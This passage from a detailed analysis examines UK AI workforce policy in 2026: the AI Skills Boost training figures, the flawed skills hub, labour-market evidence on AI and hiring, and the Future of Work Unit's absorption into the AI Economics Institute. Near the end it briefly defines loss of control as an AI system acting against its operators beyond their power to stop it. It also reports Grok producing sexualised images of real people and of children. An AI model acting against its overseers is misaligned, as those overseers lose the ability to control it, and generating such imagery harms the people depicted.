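The total covers every AI course the companies had delivered since June 2025, from basic introductions to advanced training in data science and machine learning engineering. It includes courses for their own employees and customers, and courses taken through One Big Thing, the civil service's annual training drive. The government would not publish a breakdown by company or course, citing commercial sensitivity.

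The total counts completed courses, so a person who took four is counted four times. An advanced course taken by a machine learning engineer at Google also counts, though Kendall presumably had less experienced people in mind. By April, ministers were describing the total more generously. Narayan told an MP that the programme had delivered more than a million "free" courses "to workers across the UK", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which republishes parliamentary answers. The explainer had not described all the courses as free.

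Some of this training would have happened anyway. Microsoft's UK chief executive said in the January press release that the company had already trained more than 1.5 million people in Britain in AI, which is more than the number of courses all 11 partners reported for the programme. ICAEW (2026), the chartered accountants' body, was already teaching AI fundamentals to its profession through its own scheme when it became a partner in June. According to Enterprise Nation (2026), a small-business network that also joined that month, the eight new partners included the manufacturers' organisation Make UK and the software company Adobe. The government can raise its total by signing up organisations that already run courses. To find out how much training the programme has added, officials would need to know what the partners would have done without it.

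The pace needed to reach 10 million workers depends on how many courses each person takes and what "by 2030" means. The partners delivered the first million courses in about seven and a half months, or roughly 133,000 a month. If every course goes to a different person, reaching nine million more by the end of 2030 would take about 153,000 a month, 15% more than the rate so far. If the average learner takes two, the first million courses reached 500,000 people, and the partners would have to deliver about 320,000 a month, well over twice the rate so far. If "by 2030" means before that year begins, they would need about 190,000 a month even with one course each.

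In June, Narayan was still citing the January total and promised a further update "shortly". The government does not appear to have published a newer total by early December.

### The Open University comparison

The government called AI Skills Boost the biggest targeted training programme since Harold Wilson, the Labour prime minister of the 1960s and 1970s, started the Open University. In a note to the press release, it explained that about 2 million people have Open University degrees, while AI Skills Boost aims to reach 10 million workers.

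The comparison is between a result and a target, and it counts a short online course the same as a degree. A British degree nominally takes 3,600 hours of study. If 10 million people each took a 20-minute course, their combined study time would equal that of about 900 degrees. Many of the courses are longer, but even at ten hours each, the total would equal fewer than 28,000 degrees.

Wilson's Open University is a better model for widening access. In November 2025 a member of the House of Lords told ministers that Wilson's example offered a "template" for getting more people to take AI courses, according to Westminster Brief's *AI workforce training*. The Open University let adults study for a degree at home without the usual entry qualifications. AI Skills Boost is also open to every adult, but it offers much less teaching to people with little experience.

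The government estimated that 10 million trained workers could add more than £7.5 billion a year to the economy. It assumed that training would raise the average British worker's output, about £77,000 a year, by 1%, and multiplied that gain by 10 million to get £7.7 billion.

The whole result depends on the 1%, an assumption the government described as cautious. To support it, the explainer cites International Monetary Fund research that links AI skills in Britain to pay about 7.5% to 8% higher within the same occupation. But people who already have AI skills may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and many will have learned far more than a short course can teach. The government acknowledged that its estimate was "highly uncertain". The much larger figure in the press release, up to £140 billion a year, is the top of a range that starts at £55 billion. It refers to the use of AI across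 the whole economy, with or without the training.

### How many people signed up

PwC reported in January that more than 2,000 people had registered on the hub in its first seven months. The partners had delivered a million courses by then, so nearly all of that training must have happened outside the hub.

The speech brought many more people to the hub, which had 55,952 registered learners by 19 March and 65,965 by 24 April, the latest figure that Parallel Parliament gives. Interest fell quickly once the publicity had passed, from over 1,000 new learners a day in the first seven weeks to fewer than 300 a day in the next five. Registrations do not measure the whole programme, because the partners can train people who never visit the hub, but they are the best public evidence of how many people responded to the offer of free training.

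Registering for a course is also easier than finishing one. In March a peer asked how many users had completed a course, and what share came from groups the government considers digitally excluded. In her reply, reproduced on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd gave only the number of registrations.

### The hub's cost and its faults

Most reports put PwC's contract at £4.1 million. Content Design London's *The public deserves services that are useful, usable and safe* complained that for this money the public got "a list of 14 links to courses that already existed". That may be fair to the website, but it is unfair to the contract. Lloyd put the cost at £4 million and said it also covered research, publicity and support for businesses. PwC says it has held more than 65 events around the country and consulted over 2,000 employers and learners. Still, £4 million comes to about £61 for each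 person registered by April. That figure will fall as more people join, but the money did not pay for the courses themselves.

About 60% of the more than 590 courses in the catalogue also charged a fee, according to Patel (2026) in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, an analysis for the education newspaper FE Week. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, the biggest providers, listed 137 courses between them and charged for only four. If the 60% is right, about three quarters of the other providers' courses charged a fee. The catalogue even included full master's degrees.

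The courses that led to the badge were free, as the government had promised, but a beginner could easily end up looking at a paid one. Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, told Patel that this risked excluding the people who most needed help. She feared the hub could become "a marketing tool for selling high-cost courses".

According to evinfo.info's *The new UK AI Skills Hub essentially provides links to advertisements*, the Telegraph found courses in the catalogue that did not exist or that nobody could complete, some more than 20 years old, and some that required attending workshops in rural Canada. The Conservatives called the site "embarrassing".

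The site was also difficult for some disabled people to use. PwC acknowledged that the site did not fully meet accessibility standards, according to Slashdot's *The UK Paid $5.65 Million For a Bookmarks Site*. Content Design London's *AI Skills Hub* called the number of unmet needs "utterly shameful" for a government site. Pember found the hub hard to navigate and doubted that it would suit people with low skills or little confidence online. These people, who have the most to gain from basic training, are the least likely to find a suitable course by themselves among the several hundred listed.

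One course, on AI and intellectual property, referred to "fair use", an American legal doctrine. British law has narrower exceptions, called fair dealing, for particular purposes such as criticism and private study. A worker who relied on the American rule could break copyright law in Britain.

VinciWorks, the compliance training company that owns the course, told Lovelace that it had written the module for a global audience and had updated it to explain that fair use is an American doctrine (*UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub*). It also said that it had no connection with the hub and that nobody had consulted it before linking to its material. The lack of consultation is more serious than the legal error, because nobody can vouch for a course whose owner does not know it is part of a national programme.

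In 2020 the Department for Education spent more than £1 million on an earlier training site, the "skills toolkits", which directed people to free courses in digital skills and numeracy. FE Week found that the department had counted web hits as registrations, and some courses as complete when a user had looked at a page for three minutes. The Office for Statistics Regulation raised concerns, the department stopped publishing the figures, and the site closed after two years.

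AI Skills Boost counts completed courses, a better measure than web hits. But the government has not published what each company counts as completion, so outsiders can't check whether it has repeated the mistake. Pember drew the lesson that "take-up and outcomes matter more than headline registration numbers".

### Whether prompting is enough

The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, and some specialists in AI literacy objected to training people in prompting alone. Campaigners argued in *The real cost of the UK's free AI training for all*, published by Tech Policy Press, that the courses were meant to produce better workers and consumers. They found little in the courses about people's rights, how to negotiate over the use of AI, or whether to use it at all. They wanted the government to support broader courses with local British organisations.

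The courses are slightly broader than this suggests, since Skills England's benchmark includes the risks of AI. But the benchmark does not mention workers' rights, which would be useful to know about for someone whose employer has just introduced software to monitor or assess staff. Companies that sell AI also have little reason to explain in their courses when a customer would do better without it.

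This also makes the training weaker preparation for work, because a person who learns one company's chatbot may have to start again when their employer changes supplier or the company redesigns the product. Learning to judge whether an answer is right takes longer than learning a product's controls, but it is more widely useful.

Euan Blair, chief executive of Multiverse, a training company that joined the programme in January, called AI training "the best possible insurance policy" against the changes automation would bring. He has a commercial interest in that view, but he is right that a worker who can use the new tools is usually better placed than one who can't. Training offers less protection if AI takes over the task itself, and skill in prompting may become less valuable as the tools need fewer instructions.

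### The evidence on short courses

The hub mostly provides signposting, but Skills England's own research partner has since found that employers want more than that. Ameen (2026), in *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK*, reports that they were interested in training but lacked the time, staff and money for it. They wanted flexible courses and protected time for staff, "rather than signposting alone".

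Ameen, a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, recommends training that uses real tasks from the learner's job, comes in short units that busy people can fit in, and continues as the tools change. She says learners should get paid or protected time for it and should be taught when not to use AI, which the campaigners also wanted. She warns in her executive summary that AI skills should not be treated as "a one-off course". A 20-minute lesson could therefore be a good first step if the learner has a second one to take and time at work to practise.

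The research also identifies groups that ordinary online courses tend to miss. Some low-income learners have only a phone, which many courses do not support. Some older workers find that lessons move too quickly or assume too much knowledge, and disabled learners find platforms that lack basic accessibility features. The government could fix several of these problems cheaply by setting conditions for courses that carry its badge.

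There is better evidence on what employers want than on which training works. Ameen held 23 workshops with nearly 150 organisations, studied ten cases and surveyed 536 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for online tasks. The survey targeted business owners and managers, but Ameen acknowledges that it doesn't fully represent the economy and over-represents London firms and firms already engaged with AI. In the sample, 97% of organisations used AI, far above the rate in official surveys. None of this research compares trained workers with similar untrained ones, so it can't show how much a course improves their work.

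A project in south-west England came closer to measuring results. It gave jobseekers on the Restart Scheme, a government employment programme, tutor-led lessons in digital and AI skills, individual coaching and supervised practice in 25 everyday work tasks. According to FutureDotNow's *How to be work-ready in the age of AI*, the training almost doubled their chances of getting a job, and those who found work did so sooner.

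This result is impressive, but it comes from a quick trial and was reported by one of the organisations behind it. The trial supports teaching people digital and AI skills, though the jobseekers received much more than a link to a course. The coaching may have mattered as much as the AI, and a website cannot easily provide it.

The government says it monitors and evaluates all the AI courses it funds. In April Narayan named several, including university conversion courses and Skills Bootcamps, and said that most of the evaluations were still under way. These evaluations may not cover most of AI Skills Boost, because its partners provide the courses for free. Lloyd promised to assess the hub's value for money using figures on use and surveys about skills and employability. Surveys are a reasonable start, but people who have just finished a course often overestimate how much they have learned.

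In September, *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026), a report from the Learning and Work Institute, found that British workers still lacked the skills to make the most of AI. It put the possible gain in productivity at up to £80 billion by 2035. According to *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* (Woollacott, 2026), the researchers wanted a tax credit for employers who train their staff. This would help with the cost of training, which AI Skills Boost mostly leaves to employers. Even when a course is free, the employer pays for the hours that staff spend on it. But firms might claim the credit for training they already provide.

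### TechLocal and apprenticeships

TechLocal is a much smaller scheme with the more demanding aim of getting people into technology jobs near where they live. It will spend £27 million over four years as part of the TechFirst programme, which Starmer announced in June 2025.

British businesses and training providers can bid for TechLocal money in two competitions. The first pays education providers to develop AI degrees and graduate traineeships that prepare students for particular kinds of work. The second funds projects to help people into local technology jobs. The government expects TechLocal to help employers fill or create up to 1,000 jobs, or about 250 a year. If the whole budget went on 1,000 jobs, each would cost £27,000, but some of the money will pay for courses that later students can also use.

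The wording "fill or create" makes the target easier to meet because filling existing vacancies counts towards it. A firm that uses the scheme to fill an existing vacancy has not added a job to the local economy, though the scheme may still have helped someone who would otherwise have missed out. The women Kendall hoped to help into technology could benefit from both existing and new jobs.

In October 2026 DCMS announced 10,000 work placements in the technology sector (*10,000 young people to get foot in the door*, 2026). A placement can give a school leaver contacts and something to put on a CV, but it is not a job, so the scheme is no substitute for TechLocal's 1,000 jobs.

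Apprenticeships offer longer training but have so far reached few people. The government approved a new one for AI and automation practitioners in December 2025, and 500 people had started it by the end of April 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026). Of these, 86% had already worked for their employer for more than a year. The apprenticeship therefore mostly retrains existing staff, which fits Kendall's aim of helping workers adapt but does little for young people looking for a first job.

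### The Barnsley projects

The government has tried a more practical approach in Barnsley, the South Yorkshire town it chose in February 2026 as Britain's first Tech Town. In July it invited bids to a training fund there. Barnsley Council (2026) stressed that the fund was not for "off-the-shelf solutions", a term that fairly describes most of the courses on the hub.

On 3 November the government announced four winners, who will share just over £800,000. The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) describes their plans:

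- Barnsley College will take mobile training units to hospital and social care staff and to the wider community.
- Atheni will train 140 people, most of them aged 40 or over, at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms. They will use AI adapted to their company's own documents to prepare quotes, tenders and safety paperwork.
- Fossu will work with local charities and the chamber of commerce to help 100 residents, including women returning to work and young people, use AI on problems that local businesses and communities face.
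- Optimise Cyber Solutions will help 20 small businesses move from knowing about AI to using it safely.

The town also has two schemes for jobseekers, which the Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026) announced in August. One offers six months of training with paid placements. The other helps people use AI to find vacancies, improve their applications and prepare for interviews.

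These projects follow much of Ameen's advice. An estimator at a building firm who learns to prepare a tender from the firm's own files can use the lesson the same afternoon, and a care worker is more likely to attend a session held at the hospital. The projects had only just received funding in November, so they had no results to report.

Narayan hopes the four projects will set a standard for the rest of the country, but they will be expensive to copy. The government gives numbers for only 240 people and 20 businesses. Even if the projects reached 1,000 people, they would cost about £800 a person, and training 10 million people at that price would cost £8 billion. By the government's estimate, the extra output would cover this in little more than a year if the training made people 1% more productive. One good test of that productivity gain would be to time how long staff at the six firms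 working with Atheni take to prepare a quote before and after the course.

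## Job losses and the Future of Work Unit

In her speech at Bloomberg, Kendall accepted that "some jobs will go" but said that others "will be created in their place."

Kendall listed what people already feared: fewer entry-level jobs for graduates in finance, business and law, cuts in hospitality and retail, and, as robots improve, losses across a much wider range of work, including the public sector. She made no forecast of her own. She gave no number of jobs, no date and no list of occupations, and did not say whether the people who lost old jobs would get the new ones.

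She was more specific about gains, citing two technology companies, Sage in Newcastle and Graphcore in Bristol, and a primary school teacher in her constituency who saved the equivalent of 30 days a year by using AI to plan lessons. The teacher's job is safe because a class still needs an adult in the room, but a law firm that saved 30 days a year on each trainee's work might take on fewer trainees.

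Kendall said that new technologies always destroy some jobs and create others. That is fair over the long run, but it leaves out how long people wait for the new jobs. When a technology takes 50 years to spread, an occupation can shrink as its older members retire. Kendall expected the change from AI to take only a decade. If she is right, most of the people affected will still be of working age when they lose their jobs.

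She also said that "whilst change is inevitable, the consequences are not". The first half is a little too strong, since her own department was spending public money to speed up the change. The second half was her case for government action. Ministers can't choose which tasks AI will be good at, but they can influence who loses out and how much help those people get. She promised to protect communities from "the mistakes of past industrial change", presumably meaning the mining and manufacturing towns that lost their main employers in the late twentieth century.

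Thirteen days earlier, Sadiq Khan, the Labour mayor of London, had given a much blunter warning. He said in a speech at Mansion House that AI could become a "weapon of mass destruction of jobs" without urgent action, according to V2 Radio's *Sadiq Khan* (2026). The Express Tribune's *AI risks 'mass unemployment' in London* (2026) reports that he thought London was "at the sharpest edge of change" because so many of its people work in finance, professional services and the creative industries.

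The two politicians disagreed less than their language suggests. Khan's warning was conditional, and he also spoke of AI's "huge potential benefits". Like Kendall, he announced free training and a group of experts. Government Technology's *New chair announced for London AI and Jobs taskforce* describes the group's task as finding the most serious near-term risks to Londoners and advising on practical steps. But Khan said what he thought would happen if governments did too little, and Kendall did not.

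### The unit and its panel

Kendall said the new Future of Work Unit would provide "the best analysis and evidence" on AI and the labour market and bring departments together behind a plan of practical help. The UK government's *Free AI training for all* added that the unit would run a wider AI and the Future of Work Programme and advise on when ministers should introduce new policies.

The unit sat in DSIT, but other departments controlled most of what a displaced worker would need. The Department for Work and Pensions ran benefits and jobcentres, the Department for Education oversaw colleges, the business department handled employment law and the Treasury set taxes. Kendall said all four would contribute. She announced no budget for the unit in the speech, so its influence would depend on persuading those departments.

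Another drawback of placing the unit in DSIT was that officials who found that AI adoption was causing job losses would have to tell the minister who was promoting it. The department was trying to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, and one of the programme's guiding principles was to prioritise growth through adoption. The advantage was that officials worked alongside the government's best AI specialists, including the AI Security Institute (AISI), which carried out some of the unit's research.

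The government named five members of the expert panel:

- Daniel Susskind, an economist at Gresham College in London
- Diane Coyle, an economist at the University of Cambridge
- Abigail Gilbert, co-director of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research organisation
- Naomi Weir, technology and innovation director at the CBI
- Mike Clancy, general secretary of the trade union Prospect

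IFOW, Gilbert's organisation, "strongly" welcomed the unit in *DSIT Announcement* (2026). Clancy was the only trade unionist among the five, and he describes Prospect's members as some of the most skilled workers in Britain. Nobody on the list, which may not have been complete, represented staff in shops, hotels or restaurants, although Kendall had mentioned their worries in her speech.

### What officials knew in January

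On the day of the speech, DSIT published a review of the evidence, *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026). The review was more cautious than Kendall. It said there was not yet enough evidence to answer many of the questions that mattered most for policy, and that the government had set up the unit partly for that reason.

The officials were most confident about the technology. The length of task that AI agents could complete on their own had been doubling about every seven months in fields such as coding and cyber security. In another test, researchers used more than 1,300 tasks drawn from the work of experienced professionals, who took an average of seven hours on each. Judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than an expert's in nearly half of cases. Both results date from 2025. The officials pointed out that these tasks came with exact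 instructions, whereas real work is often vague and changes along the way.

The estimate of how many workers this might affect uses figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). IMF researchers compared what AI can do with the abilities each occupation needs to measure the occupation's "exposure". They then considered the setting of the work, such as how serious a mistake would be and whether the public would accept a machine doing the work unsupervised. Where the setting favours keeping a person in charge, the IMF calls the job "high complementarity" and expects AI to help the worker. AI is more likely to take over tasks in low-complementarity jobs.

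| Share of workers | Exposed, AI more likely to help | Exposed, AI more likely to take over tasks | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| US | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Average of advanced economies | 26% | 32% | 42% |

The officials stressed that British workers were unusually exposed to AI, at around 70%, compared with around 60% in other advanced economies. But the whole difference is in the group of workers more likely to benefit from AI. The share in the more vulnerable group is 32%, the same as the average. If the IMF has sorted occupations correctly, Britain has more to gain from AI than most rich countries and about the same to lose. That is a large assumption, because researchers have done little to check such indices against what later happened to jobs.

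The review also collected experiments on how much faster people work with AI. The gains ranged from 20% in commercial and research IT support to 59% in writing, and all predate the latest reasoning models and agents. There was much less evidence that whole companies became more productive. In DSIT's survey, 56% of the firms using AI reported gains, mostly of up to 20%, but these were the firms' own estimates.

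### The productivity experiment

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an experiment that it described as an early product of the unit's research arm, and published the results on 2 February 2026. Its *AI and the future of work* explains the method. Most earlier studies had looked at a single occupation, such as programmers. The researchers wanted tasks relevant to the whole economy, so they started with a US government list of activities that occur in many kinds of job. They took the activity found in the most occupations from each of the list's four categories, then designed tasks that needed no specialist knowledge.

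They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave about half of them, chosen at random, access to a leading language model released in early 2025. The rest worked without AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better at their jobs. An AI system marked the answers against a scoring guide for each task, and people re-marked some as a check.

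| Task | Quality | Time taken | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting and specifying technical equipment | +23% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Organising and planning work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Explaining information to others | No clear change | -42% | +102% |

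Across all four tasks, people with AI scored 25% higher and earned 61% more points per minute. The second figure is less reliable because it also depends on AI users taking about 22% less time on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Points per minute also rates a mediocre answer written in five minutes the same as one twice as good written in ten, and few employers would accept that for a safety report.

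The planning task asked for forward-looking proposals, while the other three had more definite answers. The researchers concluded that AI was weaker at open-ended work. The result may also reflect unreliable marking, which makes a real improvement harder to detect. Human and AI markers agreed least on this task.

AISI acknowledged that the sample was small and called the results preliminary. If each person did one task, each group had about 60 people. Its researchers noted that the four activities occur in all 412 British occupational groups, but this is not a measure of how much of each job those activities take up. The model was about a year old when the study came out, and much better ones have appeared since.

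The experiment provides little evidence about job losses, because an employer whose staff do better work with AI may win more customers and hire, or may produce the same amount with fewer people. AISI planned a more relevant test, in which AI agents would do the tasks with very little human help.

A more productive job may not suit the person who held it before. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey told MPs to expect both automation and "augmentation", in which AI helps people do their work, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. He gave the example of banking, where technology turned some staff into relationship managers. This was good for people who could manage relationships, but may not have been good for the original tellers.

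### Whether AI has reduced hiring

The strongest British evidence of an effect comes from a working paper by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London, which DSIT's officials cited. Klein Teeselink compared job adverts across occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Adverts fell by 3.9% for each standard deviation of exposure to AI, roughly the gap between an average occupation and one clearly more exposed than most. The effect became statistically significant after about seven months and was concentrated in well-paid work. The officials wrote that it then intensified, but also that adverts returned to their original level after around 20 months, and they did not explain how both could be true.

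*Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*, which Vickers wrote for the political magazine The House before the speech, gives results for firms from what appears to be the same study. Highly exposed firms cut total employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%, and they became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. Adverts for software engineers and data analysts fell most, while those for sales representatives rose slightly. Almost all the losses were in junior positions. A 5.8% cut in those positions would reduce total employment by 4.5% only if juniors made up around three quarters of staff, so "junior" probably covers many more people than recent graduates.

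McKinsey found that job adverts for occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025. Adverts for the least exposed occupations also fell, by 21%, so more than half of the 38% fall might have happened without AI. According to DSIT's review, the number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024. Officials declined to attribute this to AI, and noted that hospitality, where exposure is fairly low, accounted for 53% of the jobs Britain lost between October 2024 and August 2025.

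Other researchers found no effect. The Yale Budget Lab looked at 33 months of American data and found that the mix of occupations was changing no faster than in earlier technological transitions. It suggested that interest rates might explain the fall in hiring. Rates began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and particularly hurt finance, information and professional services, which are also among the sectors most exposed to AI. In Denmark, researchers using records of individual workers found that AI had no measurable effect on pay or hours, even among daily users.

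These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. The Yale team looked at everyone in work, and a country's mix of occupations can stay steady for years while firms hire fewer beginners, since new recruits are a small part of the workforce. The Danish team followed people who already had jobs, so its data leave out graduates who could not find one. The King's study looked at vacancies and junior staff, where employers can cut costs without dismissing anyone. But it relied on exposure, which measures whether AI could do the work, not whether a firm had bought any, so its findings are more open to the objection about interest rates.

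DSIT's officials also cited a study of American payroll records that fits this reading. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment among early-career workers had fallen by 13% in occupations highly exposed to AI, while it stayed level or grew in less exposed ones. Like the King's study, theirs relied on exposure, so it does not prove that AI caused the fall.

British hiring was weak throughout 2026, for many reasons besides AI. According to the Institute for Employment Studies' *Budget 2026 and the labour market* (2026), 13.5% fewer people started payroll jobs in the year to August than in the same period of 2019. Vacancies fell below 700,000 for the first time since early 2021. About a million young people were not in work, education or training, and more than a quarter of unemployed 18- to 24-year-olds had been out of work for over a year.

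These figures do not separate occupations exposed to AI from others. Vacancies at firms with fewer than ten employees were at their lowest for 13 years, excluding the pandemic. These firms use AI much less than large ones do, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. The institute blamed rising costs and weak demand.

Some large employers were by then mentioning AI when they cut jobs. *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts in October as part of an efficiency drive involving AI. Barclays was a founding partner of the government's training programme, and had said in January that it had given 100,000 staff access to AI. Such an announcement does not show how many of the jobs AI had replaced, and a bank may prefer to talk about technology rather than costs.

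AI has probably made it harder for young people in both Britain and the US to start careers in the professions most exposed to it. The evidence that AI has reduced the total number of jobs is much weaker, and AI explains only part of Britain's low level of hiring.

### What people expect

Much of the public does not share Kendall's confidence that new jobs will replace the old ones. *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026), published in May, reports the first findings of a King's College London survey that will track attitudes over time. Six in ten people thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, and half expected its impact to be worse than a normal recession. One in five thought it would cause civil unrest.

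Nearly six in ten agreed with Anthropic head Dario Amodei, who predicted in 2025 that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. British data so far show no losses close to that scale. People were somewhat less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general, perhaps because they know their own work better, or because they find it easier to imagine a machine doing someone else's. Employers and men were among the more excited groups, particularly male undergraduates, even though they will soon apply for the jobs that seem most at risk.

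### From the unit to the AI Economics Institute

The Future of Work Unit was a separate unit for just over four months. Besides the review and AISI's experiment, its officials arranged for LinkedIn to share data on skills and hiring. They had hoped to publish regular updates on indicators such as job adverts in exposed occupations and how new workers were faring compared with experienced ones, if other departments agreed.

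In March Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, announced plans for a larger body, according to AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*. The Treasury and DSIT jointly launched this body, the AI Economics Institute, on 8 June. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) says that the institute absorbed the unit, its work programme and its deal with LinkedIn. The institute's chair became the economist Simon Johnson, who was also to chair the government's prize for employers.

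The institute is much better placed to find out how AI is affecting jobs. More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft promised to cooperate, and the institute will explore what data it can use from the tax authority and the Office for National Statistics. If its researchers can link these sources, they could compare firms that actually adopted AI with similar firms that did not, which would overcome the main weakness of the exposure studies. They will need to interpret the companies' data carefully, because firms that volunteer are likely to be proud of how they treat their staff, and the AI companies sell the product being studied.

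The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026) lists questions beyond jobs, covering productivity, trade, competition between firms, and how the gains are divided between workers and owners. The institute's economists will also build scenarios for employment and the public finances. They will publish "selected analysis", so ministers could keep the gloomier scenarios private.

Kendall had wanted the unit to coordinate departments and produce a plan of practical help, but the new institute "is not a policy-setting body". It took over the unit's contacts with unions and employers, while decisions stayed with individual departments. Since July the AI Taskforce has been responsible for the government's overall AI strategy, of which jobs are only one part.

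After the change of prime minister, Healey gave the institute an additional £23 million over three years in the October Budget, according to Koopman. HM Treasury also announced plans to open it to cooperation with other G7 countries. The money is modest for a research body with so many questions to study, but it is far more certain than anything Kendall offered the unit in January.

In November the Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked what ministers had discussed in cabinet about AI and entry-level jobs. Western replied for the Department for Work and Pensions on 16 November that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today", and that the government was monitoring the trends it expected. He did not describe any cabinet discussions or cite a study, although he mentioned the institute's funding.

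Western's statement is defensible, but it does not really answer a question about entry-level jobs. A firm that cuts graduate hiring from 50 a year to 30 has not replaced any workers, but 20 people have to look elsewhere. The evidence is strongest for this kind of loss.

Simon Johnson, the institute's chair, was less reassuring. In *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem* (Wong, 2026), he said it was too early to be sure, but that AI seemed likely to replace many people who do routine tasks, including white-collar workers at the start of their careers.

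Kendall had also become more worried by then. On 30 November she wrote that the effect on jobs, rather than the existential risks that had dominated recent debate, was arguably "the more immediate and pressing concern". She still believed that AI was creating companies and freeing people from repetitive tasks. But she now wrote that some jobs would decline and "others will disappear altogether", whereas in January she had said that some would go and others would be created. She complained that AI had not been a top priority for the government, and wanted a named AI minister in every department. That would restore some of the coordination she had once expected from the unit.

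### The case for more than retraining

Clancy accepted a place on the panel but wanted more than courses. In *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (Markson, 2026), he called for a national workforce plan and for workers to have "a real voice" in how employers introduce AI. His main fear was that firms would cut junior posts now and run short of experienced staff later.

Individual firms have little reason to solve this problem. Each can save money by training fewer beginners and hope to recruit experienced people from its rivals, but if every firm does this, there will soon be nobody to recruit. Online courses do not help much, because beginners need a first job. The Institute for Employment Studies thinks targeted subsidies for hiring young people would probably be better value than a general cut in employers' National Insurance, the payroll tax. It found that such subsidies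 work best alongside help for both the recruits and the employers.

Think tanks have focused on what happens to people between jobs. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) estimated in 2024 that AI could already displace about 11% of the tasks British workers do, rising to 59% once companies had built it into their systems. Carsten Jung of the IPPR told Vickers that AI agents might bring the second stage sooner than he had expected. He thought the economy might eventually adjust by itself, but that the transition "could be quite brutal for some people" without government help.

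The Tony Blair Institute estimated how many jobs AI would displace, which Kendall did not. In the scenario it considered most likely, nearly 1.5 million people lose their jobs to AI, a little under 5% of today's workforce. The losses come gradually, peaking at almost 100,000 extra redundancies a year around 2040, and new work takes about five years to make up for them. In the worst scenario, 3 million jobs are lost and the delay is ten years. The institute thought this unlikely, since AI would have to be very good at replacing workers while creating no new products or services. Forecasts to 2040 are not worth much as predictions, but these show why the delay matters as much as the total, since people could spend years on benefits.

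The UK also has the third-lowest unemployment benefit in the OECD, and Jung pointed out that people who leave a job to retrain lose their whole income. An accountant who sees her work disappearing therefore has good reason to stay until she is made redundant, when many of her colleagues will be looking for work too. Both think tanks want a stronger safety net for the most exposed workers. Kendall, who had run the benefits system for 14 months, promised in January to support people "through the jobs transition" but did not mention their income while they retrained.

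A better safety net would cost money just when the government might have less of it. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, warned in September 2026 that if AI removed jobs faster than new ones appeared, tax revenue would fall as welfare costs rose, according to International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026). The Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan had already suggested replacing the lost National Insurance by taxing companies for each AI agent doing work people used to do. A Treasury minister dismissed the idea. Duncan-Jordan was right about the revenue gap, but agents would be a poor thing to tax, because a company can do the same work with one program or a thousand copies. A tax on profits would be harder to avoid this way.

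His colleague Allison Gardner wanted employers who replace staff with AI to justify the decision and help those staff retrain. That would put some of the cost on the firms that gain, but it would not help applicants they never hired. Lord Knight, a former employment minister, was concerned about middle-aged people who lose their jobs to technology and "lose hope that they can retrain".

Retraining also has to lead to work that is likely to last, and Jung wanted the government to steer people firmly towards it. Skills England expects demand to grow most in digital technology, adult social care, construction and engineering, but only 57% of recent apprentices had started in one of the occupations it considers a priority.

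## Safety, regulation and public trust

At Bloomberg, Kendall said Britain would win only "if people have the confidence this technology is safe" and the government supported them through the changes. She offered a training target and a new unit as support. Her only safety example was her demand that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok stop making sexualised pictures of women and children. Earlier in the speech, she had praised the AI Security Institute (AISI), but as an asset that would help Britain set standards, and had promised not to "stymie business with unnecessary red tape".

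Kendall did not propose a law on the most advanced AI models or discuss loss of control, the danger that an AI system will act against the wishes of the people running it and they will be unable to stop it. Ten months later the prime minister told MPs that this danger needed urgent international action.

### The Grok case

Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network, X. Early in January 2026, reports spread that people were using the account to undress real people in photographs and to make sexualised images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, said Grok had produced non-consensual sexualised images of adults and children, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

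Kendall demanded that X disable the feature. Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted the company on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied in time, but Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026).

The investigation concerns the Online Safety Act, which requires social networks to assess the risk that users will see illegal content, take steps to prevent that, and remove such content quickly when they learn of it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to block a site in Britain.

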